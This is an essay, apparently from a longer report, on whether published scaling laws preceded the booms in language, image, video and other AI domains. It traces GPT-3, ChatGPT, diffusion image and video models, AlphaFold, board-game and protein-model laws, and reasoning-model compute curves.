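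OpenAI may already have had unpublished scaling curves when Microsoft invested in July 2019. Kaplan and colleagues say in a footnote that they had finished their work before a similar study by Rosenfeld and colleagues appeared, which was in September 2019. If the footnote is accurate, OpenAI had its results within about two months of the deal and had probably started the experiments before it. Dario Amodei, who guided the project, also had earlier experience of such curves. He was the first-named author of a 2016 speech recognition study that Hestness and colleagues cite as a case where errors fell as a power law with more data. Some people at OpenAI therefore very likely expected predictable returns from scale at the time of the deal. That does not show that Microsoft saw any curves, or that it would have refused to invest without them.

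The evidence is much stronger for GPT-3. All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and Brown and colleagues state that they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual because of the earlier analysis. OpenAI would probably have built a successor to GPT-2 anyway. But GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2, while GPT-2 had been 15 times the size of its predecessor, and a fitted curve would have been a good reason to make such a big jump in one step.

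A shortage of compute was not all that had held language models back. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern puts GPT-3's training compute at 3,640 petaflop-days, only about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the program that mastered Go for DeepMind in 2017. A leading laboratory could have afforded something close to GPT-3 some years earlier, though not necessarily with as good a network design or as much prepared text. It had less reason to expect that the money would be well spent before the scaling law was known.

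The mistake in OpenAI's advice offers evidence about what influenced the language models of 2021. Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had between 178 and 530 billion parameters, yet their developers trained all three on 270 to 300 billion tokens, almost the same amount as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's scaling law and the example of GPT-3. The shared mistake suggests a common influence, but it doesn't show whether the developers relied on the law or simply imitated a model that worked.

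Baidu's history suggests that GPT-3's example mattered more than the scaling laws. Baidu's researchers had published a scaling law for language more than two years before GPT-3, but Ganguli and colleagues place its model of that size, Ernie 3.0 Titan, among those that followed GPT-3. The law's implications for data were discouraging, and the researchers had tested older network designs. Even so, scaling laws seem to have persuaded mainly the people who measured them and had already decided to build large models, while most others waited for a demonstration.

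### What ChatGPT added

For two years before ChatGPT appeared, the public had been able to see what GPT-3 could do. OpenAI offered it through an API, a service that lets programmers send text to a model and get text back. Gwern recalls that its output had been impressing people for months by the end of 2020. OpenAI had also trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, on human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. InstructGPT was already available when Gwern wrote about it in May 2022, but neither model had reached a mass audience by the time ChatGPT appeared.

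In the same essay, Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a later note, Gwern calls this the essay's most important wrong prediction. Gwern describes ChatGPT as a somewhat better InstructGPT with a more convenient web page, and says nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw its popularity.

The timing suggests that the chat interface was the immediate trigger, since large models and human feedback had both been around for months without setting off anything similar. But the interface does not deserve most of the credit. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages continue that way. The original GPT-3 would probably have frustrated most visitors, even with the same chat window. Feedback made the model's abilities easy to use, but most of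 those abilities came from training at scale. Gwern also allows that if ChatGPT had not set off this reaction, it might have taken a stronger model such as GPT-4 to do so.

One launch is not enough to estimate how much of ChatGPT's success came from scale, but a scaling law for loss on ordinary text could have predicted only that part. It could not have predicted when a company would train its model to answer questions or put it on a free web page, and much of the 34 months between OpenAI's law and ChatGPT depended on those decisions. Other companies also reacted more to ChatGPT's popularity than to any scaling curve. Gwern describes how Google merged its two AI laboratories and directed them to build a competitor.

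### Who expected it

People who knew the law disagreed about what it meant. Kaplan and colleagues wrote of "diminishing returns with increasing scale", which is true of any power law. Early in 2020, other researchers compared two recent models, found that doubling the size had gained only 1.5 points on the LAMBADA test, and concluded that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quote this remark just before reporting GPT-3's record on the same test.

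Gwern drew the opposite conclusion from the curves, arguing in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful. Gwern thought training them might cost $10 million to $100 million, a lot for academic research but very little for a government or a large company, and expected further increases of a hundred to a thousand times. Gwern wrote the essay after GPT-3 had provided the hardest test of the scaling law so far, but most readers of the GPT-3 paper had seen the same result and dismissed it.

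Gwern's essay forecast the technology much better than it forecast how people would react. Gwern thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", but the wave of large models began within about a year.

The two readings differ mainly in the assumptions they add to the curve. Someone who assumes that budgets will stay roughly constant and that the loss is what matters will expect the field to improve by a few per cent with each doubling. Gwern assumed that budgets could grow a hundredfold, because they were still tiny compared with those of other large projects, and that small reductions in loss would bring new abilities. Kaplan and colleagues had already raised the second possibility, warning that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes. Neither of Gwern's assumptions follows from the scaling law, though both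 turned out to be right for language.

Forecasters with a good record also expected slower progress. In 2021, when OpenAI's law and GPT-3 were both public, 73 of them predicted the best score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Their average forecast was 57.1 per cent for June 2022 and 63.4 per cent for June 2023. Gopher reached 60.0 per cent in December 2021, and Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent in March 2022, as Hoffmann and colleagues report. The second miss is partly excusable, because Chinchilla used no more compute than Gopher and gained 7.6 points largely from a better split between size and data. Anyone extrapolating from the published law would have missed that improvement.

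The clearest correct forecast came in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. Ganguli and colleagues predicted that over the next few years many more developers would build ever-larger models and have strong reasons to deploy them. Several of these researchers had helped measure the original scaling law, but they did not rely on it alone, since they could also point to the commercial value of large models and to the wave of 2021, which was already under way.

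## Images and video: a law for one method, a boom built on another

Scaling laws for image and video models also came before the boom, but they described a different kind of model from the ones that became popular. In October 2020, Henighan and colleagues fitted laws for autoregressive models, which produce a picture piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Most of the popular image generators of 2022 were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. Sora, the video generator OpenAI announced in 2024, was also a diffusion model. The main scaling evidence for diffusion before 2022 was a preliminary trend fitted to four models, and detailed laws came only after the boom.

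### Tiny pictures and half-second clips

Henighan and colleagues turned images into sequences so that a transformer could process them like text. They shrank about 100 million web images to 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and listed the red, green and blue values of every pixel, row by row. An image 32 pixels a side became 3,072 numbers, and the transformer learned to predict each number from the ones before it. For images 64 pixels a side, a separate network first compressed each image into 256 or 1,024 codes from a fixed list.

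The video data totaled only about 100 hours, in some 700,000 clips that averaged half a second each. The models trained on sequences of 16 frames, each 64 pixels a side and compressed into 256 codes. In other experiments, models predicted an image 32 pixels a side from its caption. The largest of these text-to-image models had about 680 million parameters.

The loss followed a power law plus a constant floor for every kind of data, including computer-generated mathematics problems. The table shows the laws with the published constants multiplied out, with C in petaflop-days and the loss in nats per token. A token stands for something different in each row, so the losses can't be compared between rows.

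| Data | Fitted loss | Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 32 pixels a side | 2.21 + 0.143 × C^−0.10 | 21 per cent | 0.65 |
| Images from captions | 1.93 + 0.134 × C^−0.15 | 29 per cent | 0.70 |
| Video | 0.95 + 0.223 × C^−0.14 | 28 per cent | 0.71 |

Henighan and colleagues were most surprised by the last column, which shows that the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute in every domain. At that rate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model five times larger on twice as much data, which is close to OpenAI's earlier advice for language. The finding may have the same flaw as that advice, because the team read the best sizes off learning curves from long runs with a gradually falling learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues later blamed this practice for much of the error in the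 language law.

Larger image models kept getting better at classifying pictures even where the loss had almost flattened. The team measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the error rate kept falling as a power law well beyond 10 million parameters. Compared with training identical networks on the same task from a random start, learning to generate pictures first gave small models almost no advantage but helped large ones a great deal.

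Henighan and colleagues also gave discouraging estimates of the compute needed to bring a model's loss per picture within one nat of the floor, which would make it a nearly perfect model of its data. For 8×8-pixel pictures, this would take 1,900 petaflop-days, about half of what GPT-3 had used. It would take 17 billion petaflop-days for 16×16 pictures and 2.7 × 10^26 for 32×32. They pointed out that practical uses do not require a perfect model, but nobody could tell from the loss how good a model had to be before people would want its pictures.

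The paper's largest text-to-image models used only about a tenth of the information in a caption, and the trend implied that doubling this share would take about 3 trillion parameters. A reader in October 2020 had good reason to expect steady improvement from scale, but not much to suggest that models would produce convincing pictures from a typed description within two years.

### DALL-E and the change of method

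Three months later, in January 2021, OpenAI announced DALL-E, which drew pictures from written descriptions. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) describes an autoregressive transformer with 12 billion parameters, trained on 250 million captioned images. It was about 18 times the size of the largest text-to-image model used to derive the scaling law. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to design better models for small datasets, and the DALL-E team asked whether the size of the data and the models had limited progress.

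Four of the eight people who wrote the DALL-E paper had also worked on the scaling-law paper. Only three months separated the two, so work on DALL-E must have begun before the law was public. OpenAI's internal measurements could therefore have influenced the project, but an outside forecaster had almost no time to use the published law.

DALL-E differed from the models that Henighan and colleagues had measured in more than size. Ramesh and colleagues explain that a model trained to predict pixels uses much of its capacity on fine detail between neighbouring pixels rather than on the larger shapes that make an object recognisable. They therefore compressed each 256 by 256 pixel picture into a 32 by 32 grid of codes, which made the sequence 192 times shorter.

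Human judges rated DALL-E's picture more realistic than an earlier system's 90 per cent of the time. Selection helped, since DALL-E generated 512 candidates for each caption and a second model picked the best.

DALL-E showed a steep rise in ability, but few people could use it. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a study comparing several image generators, had to rely on public imitations because OpenAI had not released the trained model. Wide use came in 2022. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April, and the commercial service Midjourney and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion both reached the public that summer. If a boom requires ability and use to rise together, the image boom began in mid-2022.

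By then the leading method had changed. DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's GLIDE and Google's Imagen all produced images by diffusion. The models had also become smaller. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, lists DALL-E 2 at 3.5 billion parameters, less than a third of DALL-E's 12 billion. Stable Diffusion was designed to save computation. *Food-500 Cap* explains that it removes noise from a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computation than working on the full set of pixels. Scale still mattered, since all these systems learned from huge collections of images, but the systems of 2022 were not larger versions of DALL-E.

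### What was known about scaling diffusion before 2022

To train a diffusion model, a program adds a random amount of noise to a real picture and has the network estimate that noise. The model's loss is usually the average squared error of the estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network estimates, and repeats this up to several thousand times. An autoregressive model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token, so a scaling law fitted to that loss doesn't predict the loss of a diffusion model.

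Diffusion was already promising before OpenAI published its image scaling laws in October 2020. That June, *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, by Ho, Jain and Abbeel, reported a diffusion model that produced better small pictures than most models in the literature. The model scored 3.17 on FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones; lower is better. Anyone following the field could see from this result that diffusion worked, without needing a scaling law.

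In February 2021, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021) gave the first sign that diffusion also scaled predictably. Nichol and Dhariwal trained four models of different widths on 64×64 ImageNet images and plotted their results against training compute. FID fell in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so they drew a power law through it. They described the results as preliminary and noted that they resembled the trends Henighan and colleagues, including Dhariwal, had found.

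Nichol and Dhariwal's result counts as a scaling law for diffusion, published about 18 months before Stable Diffusion, but it is a weak one. Their largest model was three times as wide as their smallest, and so roughly nine times the size, whereas the models behind OpenAI's first language scaling law spanned a factor of about two million in size. The fit was also worse for likelihood, the diffusion measure closest to a language model's loss. Nichol and Dhariwal suggested that the lowest achievable loss might be unexpectedly high for this kind of model, or that the models had begun to memorise their training images.

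Another of their experiments shows why a forecast of the loss could mislead. They trained the same network in two ways for 1.5 million steps. The model trained directly on likelihood scored better on likelihood (3.53 bits per colour value, against 3.57) but made much worse pictures (an FID of 40.1, against 19.2). Someone choosing between the two models by likelihood, even with a perfect forecast of it, would have picked the one that made worse pictures.

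Some evidence suggests that the autoregressive law influenced diffusion research at OpenAI. Nichol and Dhariwal went on to write the DALL-E 2 paper with Ramesh, who had worked on the autoregressive laws and led the DALL-E paper. They knew that images improved smoothly with scale in autoregressive models, and two of them had checked whether the same was true of diffusion. But OpenAI might have pursued diffusion without the law, since its pictures were already good. The link is weaker still for Stable Diffusion, whose main appeal was that it needed less compute.

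### Diffusion laws after the boom

In December 2022, four months after Stable Diffusion came out, Peebles and Xie published *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. They built diffusion models around a transformer instead of the usual network and trained versions of many sizes. The more arithmetic a model did per picture, the better its FID, a measure of picture quality, after the same number of training steps. Training small models for longer did not make up the difference, because beyond a certain compute budget a larger model gave better pictures for the same total compute. The correlation was strong, but the paper did not yet give a formula for predicting the loss from a compute budget.

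Such formulas appeared in 2024. *HunyuanVideo* (2024), a paper on a video model from the Chinese company Tencent, notes that earlier studies of diffusion transformers had not explored the power laws relating compute to loss. Its developers trained seven image models, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and fitted power laws for the best model size and amount of data at each compute budget.

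One reason for the delay may be that diffusion losses are hard to work with. Even a perfect denoiser has some loss, because many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) therefore estimates this unavoidable loss and fits a power law only to the remainder. In one of its fits, ten times the compute removed only about 3 per cent of that remainder.

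The loss also jumps from one batch of training images to the next. In *Abra* (2026), a Luma AI study by Chickering, Lin and colleagues, these jumps were four to seven times as large as the improvement over 10,000 training steps. The team therefore measured the loss on 100,000 images held out from training, using a running average of the model's parameters.

Chickering and colleagues trained text-to-image diffusion models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using up to 10^22 operations, or about 116 petaflop-days. They found that these models "scale just as predictably as language models" but need about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the figure for Chinchilla. The best model size and amount of data both grew as the square root of compute. Training on twice the recommended data raised the loss by less than 0.5 per cent, but training on too little made the models much worse.

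These results allow a rough check on the 2020 advice. At one petaflop-day, the formula that Henighan and colleagues fitted for text-to-image models implies about 210 tokens per parameter, almost the same as the new figure. But the formula has model size growing much faster than data, so at 116 petaflop-days it implies only about 30, while Chickering and colleagues still recommend 200. The close match at the lower budget may be a coincidence, since a token was a single colour value in the older models and covers a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the newer ones. The disagreement at larger budgets is harder to dismiss because *Chimera* (2026), another study of diffusion, found that the best model size for images grows as about the 0.5 power of compute, well below the 0.7 in the 2020 formula.

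The later studies therefore support the 2020 claim that image models improve smoothly with scale, but not the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. The best division also depends on what the developer wants to improve. Chickering and colleagues found that the best FID came from putting more of each increase in compute into data, while the best match between picture and caption came from putting more into larger models.

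### Autoregressive models that kept up

Autoregressive image models were still improving with scale when diffusion models succeeded, so diffusion's success does not mean that the autoregressive laws had failed. Google presented Parti, an autoregressive text-to-image model, in June 2022, between DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that diffusion had "considerable momentum" but found the older approach attractive because so much was already known about scaling language models. They trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and the pictures improved at each step. The largest model set a record on a standard collection of captioned photographs, with an FID of 7.23, without having been trained on that collection.

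Parti is important evidence about the law because it shows what would probably have happened without diffusion. The method OpenAI had measured in 2020 reached the state of the art within 20 months, mainly through better image compression and a larger model. But Parti used nearly six times as many parameters as DALL-E 2 to get there. Google did not release Parti, so it contributed little to the rise in use that summer.

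Autoregressive models then fell behind on ImageNet, which researchers use to compare systems that generate images of a requested kind of object. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists an autoregressive model with 1.4 billion parameters and an FID of 15.78 (lower is better), or 5.20 when it generated extra images and discarded the worst. A diffusion model of the type used in Stable Diffusion scored 3.60 with only 400 million parameters.

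Tian and colleagues, from Peking University and ByteDance, closed this gap in April 2024 by changing the order in which the model generates a picture. A standard autoregressive model works row by row, so it fixes the top left corner before determining anything about the rest. Their system, VAR, first predicts a single code for the whole picture and then a series of increasingly detailed grids, filling in each grid all at once. It needs 10 steps per picture, while the diffusion transformers in the comparison used 250. With 2 billion parameters it reached an FID of 1.73, beating the best of those diffusion transformers, which scored 2.10.

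VAR also had its own scaling law. Across 12 models, from 18 million to 2 billion parameters, test loss fell as about the 0.20 power of model size and the 0.16 power of compute. But most of the improvement in picture quality came from changes other than scale. Switching from row-by-row drawing to the new order, at about the same model size, cut the FID from 18.65 to 5.22, a drop that no curve fitted to row-by-row models could have predicted. Several smaller changes brought the FID to 3.30. Making the model more than six times larger and discarding its worst pictures then brought it to 1.73.

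Tian and colleagues argue that diffusion transformers scale poorly by comparison, because a version with 7 billion parameters did no better than one with 675 million (2.28 against 2.27, where lower is better). The benchmark is a doubtful basis for this claim, because a set of real photographs scored 1.78, which left the best models almost no room to improve. Later results from Chickering and colleagues, who used more varied pictures and written captions, show no sign that diffusion stops improving at that size.

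### Sora and the state of video

The boom in video models came later. The 2020 forecast was more encouraging for video than for pictures, at least at the small scale it covered. Henighan and colleagues estimated that a model with about 10 trillion parameters could predict the last frame of a 64-pixel clip almost perfectly, given about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. But predicting one tiny frame from the previous 15 is much easier than producing a minute of sharp video from a sentence.

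In February 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, a diffusion model built on the kind of transformer that Peebles and Xie had introduced. OpenAI's technical report showed the same scenes at a base level of training compute, at 4 times that level and at 32 times, and the clips became visibly sharper and more coherent. The report gave no fitted law, so readers could see that more compute had helped but could not calculate how much another tenfold increase would help. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) called the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video" and credited increased training compute with simple abilities such as keeping track of objects that pass out of view.

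Fitted laws for video diffusion appeared nine months after Sora. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) fitted curves to the loss of four small models and used them to forecast the loss of larger ones, up to 1.07 billion parameters. According to Chickering and colleagues, the models used for the fit had at most 250 million parameters. *HunyuanVideo* added its own laws a month later. In 2026, *Chimera* repeated its image study on low-resolution video with 30 training runs. The best model size grew as compute to the power of about 0.56, a little faster than for images, perhaps because a video model also has to represent motion.

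OpenAI released Sora 2, which added dialogue and sound effects, on 30 September 2025, together with an app for sharing clips. It closed the app and the website less than seven months later, on 26 April 2026. *Sora API終了はいつ？* (AIUU, 2026), a Japanese guide for affected customers, gave 24 September as the closing date for the service that let programmers use the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that OpenAI gave up Sora because it consumed too much compute.

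Sora's closure does not seem to have ended the video boom. AIUU suggests Google's Veo and the Chinese models Kling and Seedance as replacements. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes Sora as one of several "side projects" that OpenAI cut because they needed many servers, while Google and xAI carried on with video. As the title indicates, OpenAI has since considered bringing it back. Sora's history shows a limit of forecasts based on loss. A scaling law can estimate how much compute a better model requires, but not whether users will pay enough to cover the cost, or whether the same chips would earn more running a chatbot.

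### Lead times

The table shows how many months after each law the systems appeared. In the first row, Stable Diffusion came 22 months after the law and Sora came 40 months after it.

| Law | DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Sora, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive images and video, October 2020 | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Diffusion images, judged by FID, February 2021 | 14 | 18 | 36 (a law for images only) |
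| Diffusion, judged by loss, 2024 | law about two years late | law about two years late | video law 9 months late |

Sora's announcement is an early date for the video boom, because the public could not use the model until December 2024. That release came 50 months after October 2020.

The first row also shows that the law contributed little to the timing of the booms. Henighan and colleagues published their image and video laws in the same paper, yet a video system as prominent as Stable Diffusion took 18 months longer to appear. The exponents would have suggested the opposite order, since ten times the compute cut the reducible loss by 28 per cent for video and only 21 per cent for 32-pixel images. Practical obstacles probably mattered more. A few seconds of video contain many times as much data as a single picture, so a useful video model costs more to train and run.

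### Does a law for one method forecast another method's boom?

Someone who read OpenAI's paper in October 2020 and predicted an image boom within two years would have been right, but the boom came from a method the paper had not measured. Whether the law can be credited with forecasting the boom depends on whether it was evidence about image generation in general or only about one method.

There is a good case that the law was about pictures rather than one method of generating them. Henighan and colleagues proposed paying less attention to the details of particular designs and more to what they had in common across a wide range of scales. Their laws held for both raw pixels and compressed codes, and later work found that diffusion models follow power laws too. The two methods also seem to need similar amounts of data. Chickering and colleagues give a figure of 200 tokens per parameter for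 diffusion, and they cite a 2025 study which found that models that generate pictures pixel by pixel do best with 200 to 400. If the data determine much of how a model scales, a law measured with one method is informative about others.

Parti strengthens the case that a forecaster can predict a field will take off without knowing which method will win. Without diffusion, autoregressive models would probably still have produced excellent images by mid-2022, although at a higher cost, and they might have spread more slowly.

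The objection is that low cost and wide use were a large part of the boom. Stable Diffusion became popular partly because its method was efficient enough for people to run it on their own computers. A scaling law describes how a given method improves with scale. It cannot be used to predict that a different method will reach the same quality with a much smaller model, as diffusion did. An investor who used the law to choose a technology would have backed large autoregressive models, which trailed diffusion on ImageNet until VAR appeared in 2024.

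Counting a scaling law for any method, even one the boom wasn't built on, also makes it easier to find a law in hindsight. For example, if Baidu's 2017 curve for image classification counted as a law for images, the lead time to Stable Diffusion would be 56 months.

The 2020 scaling law predicted the direction of progress, but not its timing, its cost or the method that would succeed. It gave outsiders a sound reason to believe that generated images would keep improving with compute, even though they were still tiny at the time. That was useful for deciding whether to follow the field, but not enough for deciding when to invest or in which company.

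The choice of rule also affects whether these cases count as evidence that laws forecast booms. If a law for any method in the domain is enough, a law came first for both images and video. If the law must describe the method behind the boom, images qualify only through the four models of Nichol and Dhariwal, and no law preceded the video boom. Even under the lenient rule, images and video should not count as two independent successes, because one team at one company published both laws in one paper and Sora was built on a design first developed for images.

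## Domains where the law and the boom came apart

Language, images and video all boomed, so these three cases are not enough to estimate how often a boom happens without a scaling law, or how often a law is not followed by a boom. Image recognition, Go and protein structure prediction all advanced sharply with no published law beforehand. Researchers have also fitted laws for board games and protein sequences without a comparable boom following. Mathematics and reasoning models are harder to classify because the answer depends on which law counts and how the domains are divided.

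### Image recognition and Go

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in ImageNet, a yearly competition to identify the objects in photographs. Within a few years, neural networks dominated the field. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) lists no power law for image classification earlier than Baidu's, from December 2017, about five years after AlexNet. Baidu found a steeper curve for images than for language, so an earlier measurement might well have looked promising.

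In Go, too, the breakthrough came before the research on scaling laws. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. Five years later, Jones (2021) described *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* as the first work on scaling laws for programs that learn by playing against each other.

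Both fields had earlier hints. Jones traces the general idea of power laws in model size back to at least the 1980s. Gwern's reading list *‘RL scaling’ directory* includes a 2013 test of how the chess program Houdini's rating changed when it searched twice as many positions. A reader could have concluded from that test that more computation would produce stronger play, but it concerned search during a game, not learning.

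Go is also an imperfect example of a boom. Go programs clearly improved, but they have few customers. The investment that followed went mainly into research, including systems that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

DeepMind may even have used networks that were too small for its compute. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, fitted a law for the best network size in two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, and extrapolated it to the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Both networks were far smaller than the size the law predicts is best. The comparison is rough because the games and network designs differ. If it is right, a scaling law could have reduced the compute DeepMind needed, but the breakthrough did not depend on one.

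These two cases show that a boom can start without a published scaling law. They are weaker evidence against using scaling laws as a signal today. Hardly anyone was fitting such curves before December 2017, so a boom in 2012 or 2016 had little chance of following one.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a better counterexample, because it appeared after OpenAI had published its scaling laws for language. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 contest, DeepMind's program placed the backbone of the typical protein with an error of 0.96 ångströms,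 less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

No scaling law for structure prediction appears to have preceded this result, and the model's size does not explain it. *FastFold* (2022), a study of how to train the model faster, reports that AlphaFold has 93 million parameters. GPT-3, published in the month the contest began, had about 1,900 times as many. But the parameter count understates the computation AlphaFold required. Training took 11 days, and the intermediate results in one part of the network could fill more than 20 gigabytes of memory.

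Jumper and colleagues credit a design that incorporates knowledge about proteins. The network compares a protein with evolutionarily related sequences, since parts that touch tend to change together. It also updates its estimates for pairs of amino acids by considering three amino acids at a time, because the distances between any three points have to be consistent. Then it feeds its predicted structure back in to refine it.

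A scaling law fitted to DeepMind's previous system could not have predicted these changes, because the 2020 version was, in the team's words, "a completely different model". A law fitted to the new system might also have been misleading. Compound reports that OpenFold, a later re-creation of AlphaFold, reached similar accuracy with only 10,000 varied protein chains, and about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in the first 3 per cent of its training compute. A forecaster who saw such a flat curve would have been right to expect little more from scale, but could still have missed the importance of what the model could already do.

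### Board games after the law

Jones found a reliable scaling law for the board game Hex, but it led to no boom. In Hex, two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 to 9 cells a side, using AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and learns entirely from games against itself. Training and testing together took only about 600 GPU-hours.

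Jones measured playing strength in Elo, the rating system used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Between random and perfect play, multiplying the training compute by ten added about 500 points, enough for the stronger version to win about 95 per cent of games against the weaker one. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the largest board needed about 118,000 times as much as the smallest. Curves fitted to small boards also predicted the results on larger ones, so the law covered the difficulty of the problem as well as the size of the model.

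Neumann and Gros found equally regular laws in their two games. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so if Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the underlying playing strength follows a power law. In both games that strength grew as the 0.55 power of compute, so a player with ten times its opponent's compute has an expected score of 78 per cent. The trend continued until the programs played almost perfectly, then flattened.

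That ceiling is one reason no boom followed, since a program that already plays perfectly cannot improve. Another is lack of demand. Programs had also surpassed people at Hex on large boards by 2020, before Jones published the law.

A defender of scaling laws as a signal could reasonably reply that Hex was never a candidate for a boom, and that only commercially valuable domains should count. The forecast would then depend partly on judging a domain's commercial value, which a forecaster can do without a fitted curve.

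### Proteins, DNA and single cells

Protein language models are a stronger test, because drug companies would pay for good ones. These models treat a protein's chain of amino acids as text and learn to predict parts of it. *RITA* (2022) fitted a scaling law to four models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, and concluded that scaling up helped protein models significantly more than language models.

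The evidence was thin. The four models spanned only about a factor of ten in size, and the conclusion rested on an exponent of 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for language. That 0.5 matches Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. If *RITA* measured the same thing, its higher exponent means that more of any increase in compute should go into model size, not that the loss falls faster.

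In *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024), Serrano, Ciudad and Molina trained a model with 35 million parameters that predicted sequences about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion. They also found that the training loss levelled off.

Compound describes the same problem in practical tasks, where some protein and DNA models with 15 to 100 billion parameters have performed worse than models with 30 to 100 million. It blames a lack of variety in the data. Public archives hold enormous numbers of sequences, but when the curators of one widely used collection group sequences that are at least half identical, fewer than 70 million groups remain. A larger model can learn little from thousands of near-copies. Two DNA models, AlphaGenome and GPN-Star, do beat simple baselines, which Compound attributes to their design. GPN-Star, for instance, uses the evolutionary tree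 that relates different species.

Others still read the protein laws as a reason to build larger models. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) points out that these models seem undertrained even after far more training than a language model of the same size would need. This is evidence that further training would lower the loss, but it is weaker evidence for adding parameters, and it doesn't show whether a lower loss would help biologists. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) found no comprehensive study of how more data affects predictions of protein fitness, meaning how well a protein variant works.

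Whether protein models failed to boom is also debatable. The same 2025 paper says protein design is in "a period of explosive growth", and Serrano and colleagues write that protein language models have transformed biological research. Use and interest have clearly grown, though AlphaFold is at least as likely a cause as the 2022 law. The law's specific prediction that much larger models would be much better has held up poorly.

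The evidence for single-cell models is more one-sided, but it comes from Compound alone. These models predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when, for example, a researcher switches one gene off. Some have billions of parameters, yet almost none has beaten basic statistical methods such as linear models, which add up weighted effects. Often more than 90 per cent of the entries in the data are zeros, and Compound puts the noise at 3 to 30 per cent. Compound gives no date for a scaling law in this field, so single-cell models cannot count as a false alarm, but they show that developers can spend heavily on scale without good evidence that it will work.

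### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. On AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12 per cent.

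OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used in training and one against the compute used while answering. In both, accuracy rose fairly steadily with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI gave no formula and left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could see that more compute helped but could not calculate how much they would need to reach a given accuracy. OpenAI released the charts together with the model, so they gave outsiders no advance warning.

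Other companies increased their spending before anyone published a detailed law. In October 2025, 13 months after o1, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reported that reinforcement learning compute had grown more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, with a similar jump between two versions of xAI's Grok. They still described the methods for scaling it as "more art than science". Their study used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and fitted this formula:

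R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of test problems that the model solves after training with compute C. R₀ is the share it solved at the start, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 21 per cent, with a ceiling of 61 per cent and B equal to 1. It reaches 41 per cent at C_mid, 51 per cent with three times that compute and 57 per cent with nine times.

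The curve is S-shaped because a success rate has a lower and an upper limit. Far beyond the midpoint, the gap to the upper limit shrinks as a power law, much like a language model's reducible loss. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and extended it to 100,000. The later results closely followed the extended curve.

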